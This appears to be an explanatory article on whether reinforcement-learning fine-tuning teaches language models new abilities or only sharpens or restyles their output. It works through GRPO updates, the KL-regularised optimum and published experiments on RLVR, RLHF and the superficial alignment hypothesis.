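# Whether reinforcement learning teaches language models or only fits their text to a reward

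## What does the claim say?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers first train the model to predict text. Then they have it write responses, score each one, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Since 2024, developers have also used it to build reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before they answer.

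Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a language model anything. Part of the disagreement is over imprecise wording. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a textbook, says that ordinary fine-tuning does not always give a model "an understanding of which answers are genuinely good", and presents RL as the next step. Critics reply that a number attached to a piece of text cannot convey understanding, and that the training only shifts the model's output towards whatever scores well. Both sides accept the results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, gathered views from both camps and found nobody who denied that reasoning models produce significant and accurate work. An OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May.

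### The stages of training

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and repeating this produces a response. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

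Pretraining sets most of those weights by next-token prediction on a very large body of text. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens at this stage. The result is a base model, which predicts text and has had no RL. In an example from Lambert's *RLHF Book*, Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with the correct name, George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, news items about executive orders, and a calendar entry for the year 2009. Pretraining had not taught it to stop after the name, because web pages seldom stop there.

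Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, selected body of data. The K2-Horizon flagship's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-training mix to which the developers deliberately added instructions and "thinking traces", meaning written-out reasoning. After this training, a model given the words about the president has already seen many questions followed by direct answers. A recent base model has therefore learned to predict more than ordinary web pages, and an ability it shows before RL may have come from worked solutions that its developers chose.

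In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example responses for the model to imitate. Someone might write a sentence naming Bush, and training would raise the probability of that sentence, token by token. Around this point the software also begins to wrap each prompt in markers that show where the user's words end and the reply starts. PyTorch's guide to post-training points out that the basic interface stays the same, so a chat is still text for the model to continue.

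In RL fine-tuning, the model trains on its own responses instead of example responses. Each response gets a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lockwood gives a typical record, with a prompt about why the sky is blue, a two-sentence response about the scattering of light, and a score of 0.86.

The two main kinds of RL fine-tuning get that number from different places. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict which of two responses people prefer. Raters might compare a reply that gives only Bush's name with one that adds the dates of his two terms. If they mostly choose the fuller reply, the reward model scores such replies higher and RL makes them more common. After RLHF and other post-training, Tülu 3 405B answers the *RLHF Book*'s prompt with the name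 and then the dates.

In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the reward model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. A check on the president prompt would look for "George W. Bush" and ignore tone, length and dates. Developers mostly use such checks for mathematics and code, where a program can compare answers or run tests. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means and hardly at all in the structure of the algorithm.

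The order of the stages varies. The Olmo 3 team ran SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR. The K2-Horizon team trained five RL specialists from the mid-trained flagship, merged them into one model, and finished with SFT. RL has usually taken a small share of training compute. The *RLHF Book* reports that the RL for DeepSeek-R1, the model that popularized RLVR, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, while pretraining its base model took 2.8 million. RL's share has been growing since.

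### The argument

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, puts the sceptical case to Quanta Magazine in a careful form. A reasoning model, on his account, does not have to acquire a general procedure for solving problems. It has to absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to reproduce them on the way to a result that a check will accept. "Most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm," he says. A blunter version, common in public argument, runs as follows:

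1. A reward is a number that a person, a scoring model or an automatic check gives to a piece of text.
2. RL fine-tuning makes text with high numbers more probable, and that is all it does.
3. The product is therefore a model whose text fits the reward.
4. Fitting text to a reward is not learning.
5. So RL fine-tuning teaches the model nothing.

The claim's description of rewards is nearly right but needs a correction for models that act through tools. In the K2-Horizon training, the model worked in a sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. That kind of reward depends much more on what the text brought about than on how it reads. The description of training is also fair, if one adds that the model itself writes the text that training makes more or less probable. *Controllable AI* (2026) treats this as the main difference from the earlier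 stages, which use fixed targets.

The inference from "fits the reward" to "not learning" is flawed, because a model can come to fit a reward by working out the right answer more often. It can also do so through surface fit, a change in wording, format or manner that raises the score without changing what the model can work out. If the check accepts only correct solutions and the problems are new each time, surface fit will not satisfy it for long. The premises don't establish which kind of fit has occurred in a given model.

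Pretraining also scores text, using the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If scoring text cannot teach a model anything, then the base model has learned nothing either. Some critics accept this and apply their argument to all training on text. Others credit pretraining with nearly everything the model can do, so they need a separate argument for why a model can gain an ability from prediction errors but not from rewards.

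People who make this claim can point to two differences between RL and training on example responses. An example response supplies a target for every token, whereas an RLVR reward is one digit for a whole response. A reward also acts only on responses that the model already writes at least occasionally. If every attempt at a problem scores 0, there is no success to make more likely. The second point is serious, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that RL works with material the base model provides. Experiments are needed to determine whether many small shifts can add up to something the base model could not do.

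### Four claims under one slogan

"RL only fits text to a reward" can mean at least four things.

The style claim is that RL changes only wording, format and manner, so all its effects are surface fit. Its best-known relative is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed by Zhou and colleagues in *LIMA* (2023), that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining. People who hold the style claim often picture a detachable layer of politeness over an unchanged core. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects that RLHF alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. This refutes the picture of a separate layer, but a change to those weights could still affect only style.

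A less skeptical claim is that RL sharpens a model, meaning that it raises the probability of responses the base model could already produce, without adding new ones. Yue and colleagues hold that current RLVR does only this. Verma (2026) takes the same view in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book with a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The question is open. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) covers both such findings and work in which long RL training led models to strategies absent from the base model.

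The claim that no learning takes place is about the training process, regardless of what that process produces. In *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) would call the training of language models a fast form of evolution rather than "learning". Buckman draws the same comparison in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*.

The no-understanding claim is about the finished model. Bender and Koller (2020) are its standard representatives. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), Bender and Koller argue that a system trained on linguistic form alone cannot understand what expressions mean.

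*RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual way of modelling the training as a decision problem is so degenerate that it does not quite need the RL apparatus. This is a complaint about the word "reinforcement", so it is not a fifth version of the claim. A simpler training method could produce the same model, with the same abilities.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and after RL it solves the problem in nine out of ten, by a method it sometimes used before. This is consistent with the sharpening claim, because RL has added no new solution, but it contradicts the style claim, because a person who asks once now usually gets a right answer where before they usually got a wrong one.

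Measured gains in this sense can be large. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with RLVR. The model's single-attempt score rose from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 71.1% to 84.4% on the easier MATH-500 set. Even if all of this gain is sharpening, the model became almost twice as likely to solve an AIME problem on the first try. Defenders of the style and sharpening claims agree that RL adds no abilities, but a defender of the sharpening claim expects gains like these, while a defender of the style claim has to explain them away, perhaps as correct answers that the grader could not parse until RL fixed their format.

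Whether a system has an ability is also a separate question from whether it understands anything. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which uses complex statistical associations that nobody can spell out. One can accept that AlphaFold has this ability without concluding that it understands proteins. Likewise, RL could give a language model an ability that its base model lacked, and the claim that the model understands nothing could still be true. Conversely, if pretraining had produced some understanding, RL might only sharpen what the model could already do.

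Whether a process counts as learning doesn't settle whether it produces new abilities. Natural selection produced eyes and wings, which gave animals new abilities, but few people would say that a species learned to fly. Similarly, Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro grant that language models have considerable grammatical competence but refuse to say that the models learned it. A clerk who picks up the house style for letters, however, has learned something, even though he can't do any sums that he couldn't do before. RLHF could therefore change only a model's style and still count as learning.

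### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | A better prompt or a repaired answer format brings the base model level with the tuned one | The tuned model is right more often even when both use the same format |
| Sharpening only | Given many attempts, the base model solves whatever the tuned model solves, by the same methods | The tuned model solves problems that the base model fails at any realistic number of attempts |
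| Not learning | RL fine-tuning fails a definition of learning that people and animals pass | RL fine-tuning meets the definitions already in use for animals |
| Not understanding | Success breaks when a familiar problem appears in an unfamiliar form, or a sound argument shows that text cannot supply meaning | Success carries over to unfamiliar forms, through internal steps that match the reasons why the answer is right |

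The style and sharpening claims are empirical, but tests of them can mislead. "Could already produce" needs a limit on the number of attempts, because random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Yue and colleagues concede this and base their argument on budgets of roughly a hundred to a thousand attempts. They also checked samples of the written reasoning by hand, since a model that makes many attempts at a mathematics problem will sometimes reach the right number by luck. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when mid-training data contain the test problems, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise scores as much as rewards for correct answers. They also note that repairing a prompt template can improve scores more than RL does. Neither kind of gain is much evidence of what RL teaches, and outsiders can rule such gains out only when they can inspect the data.

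No experiment will settle the claim that models don't learn until its defenders say what learning requires. The claim that models don't understand is partly a prediction about where they will fail and partly a thesis about meaning that test scores can't confirm or refute.

Most of the published experiments use small open models, because the leading companies keep secret how theirs work. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine, including sceptics, agreed that failures found in such models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. The same caution applies to sharpening. Finding a ceiling in a model with four or seven billion weights after a short RL run doesn't by itself show that the ceiling holds for much larger models trained with far more RL.

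## How does a reward change what a model writes?

The second premise of the blunt argument was that RL only makes high-scoring text more probable. This is a claim about an algorithm that is short enough to work through by hand.

### One update

An RLVR update starts with the model writing several responses to a prompt using its current weights. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model writes four responses. One splits the product into 340 + 68 and reaches the correct answer, 408. The other three contain errors and end at 398, 404 and 418. A program compares each final answer with 408 and returns the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0.

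The training software then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the model usually does on that prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate what is usual. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper recipe, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek later used for R1. GRPO takes the average of the group as its estimate:

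advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean reward here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four responses had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been 0 and the prompt would have contributed nothing to that round.

The last step changes the weights. For any response, the software can compute the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in which to nudge the weights to make that exact response more likely. RL researchers call the model a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The update, called a policy gradient step, is then:

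new weights = old weights + η × average of [advantage × ∇ log π(y | x)]

Here ∇ log π is the gradient just described, the average is over the sampled responses, and η is a small step size (0.000001 in *DeepSeekMath*). The published version of GRPO also limits how much a round can gain by changing any one token's probability, and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model.

The formula comes from a line of calculus that *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) traces to Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. Training aims to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(y | x) × reward over all possible responses. There are far too many responses to compute that sum. But the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so the gradient of the sum equals the average of reward × ∇ log π over responses the model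 itself writes. A handful of samples gives an unbiased estimate of that gradient. Subtracting the group mean from each reward leaves the expected direction for a prompt the same and makes the estimate less noisy.

The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier, which determines how large the step is and whether it follows the gradient or goes against it. The gradient itself depends on the response and the current weights, and would be the same if a person had supplied the response as an example to imitate. The software never includes the reward in the model's input text, which is why some writers say that a model never receives its reward.

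The multiplier is also the same for every token in a response. In the successful response, the step "17 × 4 = 68" is reinforced with the same weight as "Let me see" at the start. One response isn't enough to tell which of the two mattered. Over many responses, though, "Let me see" comes before failures about as often as before successes, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, while "17 × 4 = 68" comes mostly before successes and becomes more likely. Separating useful steps from incidental ones this way is slow and noisy. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when only one response in a group succeeds, the update reinforces only that response, including whatever was accidental in it. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 responses per question.

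*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows how GRPO's multipliers depend on the model's success rate p. A correct response gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). At p = 0.25 these are the +1.73 and −0.58 above, and at p = 0.9 they are +0.33 and −3. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to rare outcomes, such as a correct response to a hard question or a wrong response to an easy one.

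### Where the updates lead

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model trained only to maximize reward, until it could improve no further, would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or share it among several if they tie. A model that always gives the same reply to a request for a story would be optimal by this measure.

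Developers have usually prevented this by subtracting a penalty for change. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, multiplied by a coefficient β. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

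Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. It rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the formula's distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the policy matches the formula.

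Suppose the checker accepts 408 only if the model puts it in a box, as many mathematics graders require. Before RL, the model gives a correct boxed answer 5% of the time, a correct answer without a box 25% of the time, and a wrong answer 70% of the time. Only the correct boxed answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.25, the formula multiplies its probability by exp(4), or about 54.6, before rescaling.

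| Response | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward ÷ 0.25) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and boxed | 0.05 | 1 | 2.73 | 0.74 |
| Correct, not boxed | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Wrong | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

A strict grader that accepts only boxed answers would show a rise from 5% to 74%. A lenient grader that accepts 408 in any format would show a rise from 30% to 81%. Of the 69 points gained under the strict grader, about 18 come from answers that were already correct and only gained a box. The other 51 come from answers that had been wrong. The style claim would therefore explain about a quarter of this gain, but an experimenter who used only the strict grader could not separate that part from the rest.

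The example also shows how a reward for format can raise correctness without rewarding correctness as such. Making boxed correct answers more common reduces the share of wrong ones. If the checker had accepted 408 with or without the box, the formula would have put overall correctness at 96%, and the box would have stayed as rare among correct answers as before.

The formula doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses that earn the same reward. The ratio of unboxed correct answers to wrong answers, for example, was 5 to 14 before and remains 5 to 14. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) therefore describes the ideal result of RLVR as a filter, which changes the total probability of the accepted responses but not their relative shares. This is the purest form of the sharpening claim, and it is a theorem for an ideal optimum on a single prompt.

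### Can RL only select what is there?

People often state the sharpening claim as "RL can only select what is there". The formula partly supports this because it multiplies each response's original probability, so a response that had zero probability before RL still has zero probability afterwards. Davis and Recht make the practical point that no refinement of the policy gradient will help if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

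Training has no practical way to find a response that is possible but very rare, even if the formula strongly favors it. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 1. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula would multiply that probability by about 72 billion before rescaling, making the response almost certain. But a policy gradient step uses only sampled responses, and with 64 samples at a time, this one would first appear after roughly 15,600 visits to the same question.

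In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue that RL fine-tuning redistributes probability among the outputs that earlier training left possible. They therefore varied how often models produced the rewarded text before RL. They rewarded several small models for producing one film quotation, giving 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A model that initially produced the line 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%, while one that started at about 0.5% reached only 10%. When the researchers first trained models to avoid the line, so that it never appeared in 10,000 samples, the rate stayed at zero after RL.

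The starting model matters a great deal, but that doesn't show that RL can only select among responses the model could already produce. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model's last layer gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite response that the sampling rules allow has some probability too. "Could already produce" therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. Sampling also can't prove that a solution is absent. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 2,700. A claim about what RL adds should therefore describe how likely responses are and how training changes those probabilities.

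Repeated rounds of training can change a response's probability a great deal, even when each round changes it only modestly. The multipliers compound if each round starts from the previous round's result and the penalty measures drift from there. With β = 0.25, a response that starts at 0.1% goes to about 5% after one ideal round, 75% after two and 99% after three. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that resets the reference model in this way. Mroueh kept the original reference fixed and still proved, for an idealised GRPO, that the success rate settles above where it began, provided that it began above zero. Even with compounding, the model must still sample a success in the first place.

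The larger gap in the argument is that the formula treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all prompts. An update on one question therefore changes the probabilities of answers to others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) calls the size of this effect the per-step influence of one problem on another. Roughly, if two responses depend on the weights in similar ways, their probabilities rise and fall together.

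A long solution is a chain of steps, and the model has to get every step right. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time, its chance of a complete solution is 0.25 to the tenth power, or about one in a million. If practice on shorter problems raises its reliability on each step to 90%, that chance rises to about 35%, even though training never sampled or rewarded a solution to that problem. RL has selected among steps the model could already take, and the model can now write a solution it would almost never have written before. Whether to call that selection or a new ability is partly a matter of terminology, but a user would clearly notice the improvement.

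Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that learning easier problems can make harder ones learnable through reinforcement learning (RL). They studied a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models. It could already perform each of a set of operations, and RL had to teach it to chain them in the right order. Trained from a nearly random start on long chains alone, it made almost no progress, because the gradient shrinks exponentially with length. When the training mixed lengths, it learned the short chains first, which let it solve slightly longer ones often enough to learn from them. Where the gaps in difficulty were large, progress stalled for long periods and then jumped. The researchers saw the same pattern in training runs on multiplication, where problems with more digits were harder.

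In practice, progress from easy problems to hard ones can be uneven. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that most of the improvement came from easier examples, and that models gained little on hard subsets even when training concentrated on them. During prolonged training, the models began to acquire new abilities but forgot how to solve some of the easier problems.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of shared weights by training a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication questions. They avoided sampling error by computing the exact probability of all 100 possible two-digit answers. For each question, their deliberately faulty checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong one. A pure filter would have left wrong answers at their starting share of 12.8% of accepted responses. When each faulty answer was accepted on only one question, their share fell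 to 2.5%, because the other 63 questions penalised that answer and the penalty carried over. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16%, though single runs ranged from 2% to 56%. When the researchers gave each question its own parameters, the number of questions that shared an error made almost no difference.

The filter therefore describes gradient steps poorly, even in a very small network. Carry-over can suppress a mistake or a good method that is isolated, and spread one that is common. Li and colleagues also show that gradient steps depart from the filter within a single prompt. Of two equally rewarded responses, the more probable one gains faster because it is sampled and reinforced more often. This makes actual RL more prone than the formula suggests to settle on one solution and neglect the others.

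The reward can also affect which problems a model can learn to solve. Clay and colleagues took one problem from the 2025 AIME competition, which their starting model solved 3.9% of the time. Training with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise raised this to 10.2%. When they then had a second model give partial credit for five intermediate results, the success rate reached 92.2%. They conclude that the supposed limit on what RL can teach comes from all-or-nothing rewards rather than from RL itself.

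That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. A model that succeeds 3.9% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 128 attempts, so a defender of the sharpening claim would say that the model could already solve the problem. When the researchers started from a version with a success rate of zero, partial credit did not lead it to the final answer either, though it did learn to earn more of the credit. The experiment also covered only one problem, and the milestones came from its known solution. It does establish that a reward can give a model information about how to solve a problem, as well as whether the result is right, and that this can keep training going when it would otherwise stall.

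### Supervised training under another name?

The policy gradient looks so much like the update for imitating examples that several researchers doubt whether it should be called RL. Davis and Recht reduce the popular algorithms to one procedure, which samples answers, gives each a weight, and makes an ordinary supervised update with those weights. The weight is always 1 in SFT and is the advantage in RL fine-tuning.

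Davis and Recht find that when rewards are 0 or 1, every training method they examine maximises an increasing function of p, the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Basic REINFORCE maximises p itself. Training only on the correct samples maximises something close to the logarithm of p, and GRPO something close to the arcsine of its square root. On a single question, these functions all have the same optimum, which is to put all the probability on correct answers. Over a set of questions, they weight the questions differently. Under GRPO's function, a small gain on a question the model gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same gain on one it gets right half the time. Under the logarithm, it counts fifty times as much. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself.

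For RLVR, then, "fitting text to a reward" means raising the probability that the checker will accept the answer.

*RL in Name Only?*, co-authored by Kambhampati, reaches a similar reduction by a different argument. RL theory was built for agents that act in a changing environment and have to work out which of their actions led to a later reward. *RL in Name Only?* identifies two assumptions in the usual set-up for language models that remove both difficulties. The first is that the state of the environment is the text so far, so each action only adds a token to it. The second is that the reward comes at the end and is spread evenly over all the tokens. This leaves a contextual bandit problem, in which the model receives a prompt, chooses a whole response and gets one reward. Apart from the KL penalty and the limits on step size, GRPO then only makes accepted responses more likely and rejected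 ones less likely.

The team tested this by training models that way, with equal weights for right and wrong responses in place of GRPO's advantages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 65.3% to 91.5% with the simpler method and to 92.1% with GRPO. The gap was wider on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 65.9% with the simpler method and 71.4% with GRPO. When the team trained the same model on only the wrong responses, it scored zero on Countdown, so at least on that task it needed correct ones to copy.

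One of their findings does support the critics on response length. GRPO divides a response's advantage by its length, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a wrong 100-token answer gets. In the Countdown runs, wrong responses grew much longer during training, while correct ones grew only slightly. At least some of this growth comes from how GRPO divides the penalty, though people had taken such growth as a sign that models were learning to think for longer.

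The description of the set-up as a bandit is uncontroversial, and Clay and colleagues, who argue that RL can teach new behaviour, use it too. It fits less well when a model works through tools, because the environment then adds material that the model did not write. *RL in Name Only?* goes further and infers from the equivalence that current methods may only refine abilities already present in the pretrained model. That doesn't follow, because the equivalence concerns the form of a single update, and the base model got its abilities through supervised updates of the same form.

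For the same reason, neither analysis shows that RL fine-tuning teaches nothing. Researchers usually call supervised training supervised *learning*, so the earlier point about pretraining still applies if RL reduces to SFT. *RL in Name Only?* does not draw the sceptical conclusion. It objects to the assumptions now in use, but says that RL in a broader sense can be a great tool for language models.

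Korbak and colleagues also object to the name, for a reason that further weakens the sceptical conclusion. The KL formula has the form of Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The old model corresponds to the prior belief, the reward to the evidence, and the new model to the revised belief. A person who follows Bayes's rule also only shifts probability among possibilities that already had some, so if that ruled out learning, it would rule out the textbook model of learning from evidence. The parallel has limits, since a reward may record what a rater happened to like rather than a fact about the world.

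A worked solution by a human expert can contain a method that the model has never used, whereas in RLVR only the mark comes from outside, and a mark of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each. If each response were marked 0 or 1, one pass through all the questions would supply at most 9.2 million bits, or a little over a megabyte. That is tiny compared with the text used in pretraining, so RLVR is unlikely to teach a model many new facts. The limit matters less for teaching a procedure, because a few bits can be enough to show which of two methods works.

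Training a model on text it writes itself also has an advantage. DeepSeekMath compared two ways of training a 1.3-billion-weight model on its own correct answers. One used only answers from the starting model, while the other used answers from the current model as it changed during training. The two did about equally well early on, when the current model had hardly changed, but the second later did clearly better.

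## Does training on human preferences teach more than style?

The claim that training teaches only style is more plausible for RLHF than for RLVR, because raters see a reply's tone, length and layout along with its content, and the reward model can learn to reward any of them. But the best-known evidence for the claim comes from an experiment that used no RL.

### A thousand examples

For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 prompts and answers. Three quarters came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The team wrote most of the rest in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. They used ordinary SFT, with no preference data.

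Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. On their account, alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", so a small set of examples should be enough to tune it.

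The experiment supports a narrower claim because it measured which answers people preferred, largely on open-ended requests for advice or writing, which often have no wrong answer. DaVinci003 also started from a different base model, so its loss is weak evidence about what RLHF had added to it. GPT-4, which was also trained with RLHF, still won outright 57% of the time.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests and checked how highly the base model ranked each token the tuned model chose. For Llama 2 and its chat version, the chosen token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The largest shifts were mostly in words like "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while the two models mostly agreed on the facts in the answers. Lin and colleagues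 then gave untuned base models a fixed prompt with three carefully styled examples. As the style claim predicts, the prompted models matched or beat some tuned models on their tests, including the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, which had received both SFT and RLHF.

However, the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to how much they matter. At the percentages above, a 200-token answer has about 45 positions where the base model would have ranked a different token first, including about 16 where the tuned model's choice was not in the base model's top three. Any of these tokens can change everything after it, and a few opening words may start a whole line of reasoning. The count misses such effects because Lin and colleagues gave the base model the tuned model's text up to each position, so it never had to continue from its own earlier choices. Only one of their three pairs of models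 involved RLHF, and the shifts looked much the same in the other two, so SFT alone may account for most of this change in style.

In the *RLHF Book*, Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, with a smaller gain in capabilities, but he also calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. He compares a base model to the chassis of a racing car, which sets limits but leaves a team room to find a lot of speed over a season. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training. He also says that base models trained with RL on mathematics learn to write out long reasoning and then score higher on a range of tests. These are good reasons not to call post-training as a whole superficial, but they don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the OLMoE figure covers all of post-training and the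 mathematics result belongs to RLVR.

### Style levels off before accuracy does

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the prediction that a few examples should be enough. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* they fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on progressively larger sets of examples for mathematics, code, instruction following and questions that require combining two facts. Scores kept rising with more data, roughly along a power law. They then used GPT-4o to classify the models' errors. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training sets grew to full size.

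They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the first copy got 14.7% of the answers right and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using the prompt from LIMA, it rated the LIMA-trained copy's answer better in 84.4% of cases and the more accurate copy's in 0.24%. A reward model trained on such judgements would favour a pleasant explanation with the wrong total. GPT-4o did better on the questions that combine two facts, where it rated the more accurate copy's answer better in 57% of cases and the other copy's in 20%.

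All of this was SFT on worked examples, and Raghavendra and colleagues left RLHF to future work. They showed that fine-tuning can improve more than style, and that the kind of comparison LIMA relied on can fail to detect that improvement.

### What does "superficial" mean?

Part of the dispute comes from the meaning of "superficial". In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) call something superficial if a model can acquire it through changes to only its last layer, which outputs the token probabilities. They froze the rest of the Llama 2 base models and trained the last layer to imitate the chat versions.

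Changing the last layer of the base models was enough to remove all the toxic and harmful answers they had given in tests, as full tuning did. It also recovered 78% of full tuning's gain in truthfulness and 58% of its gain in school mathematics. The smaller base model solved 3.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 14.0% after the change to its last layer and 23.0% for the full chat version.

In one example, a question about a bakery bill, the base model added three prices per dozen and ignored how many dozens the customer had bought. With the new last layer, it worked through the purchases in order and correctly found that they cost $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. The change in style improved the working, because a model that writes out its steps can use them in later steps, but it did not fix the addition. The two totals differ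 by a single digit, so a count of changed tokens would barely reflect the error.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) see no reason to confine superficial knowledge to the last layer. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* they measure information instead. A task T consists of a range of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that level:

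C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

They write C(T at δ | θ) for the same quantity when the program may also use a model's weights, θ. The program's length includes the compressed size of any training data, prompt or extra weights it needs, but not standard Python libraries. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, C(T at δ) is large and C(T at δ | θ) is small.

The programs were short. Without adaptation, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as 545 characters of plain text, brought the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image, brought it to 78.4%. These lengths are upper bounds, since no procedure can find the shortest program in general.

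The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly helped it. Some of that difference may come from GSM8K training problems in the post-training data.

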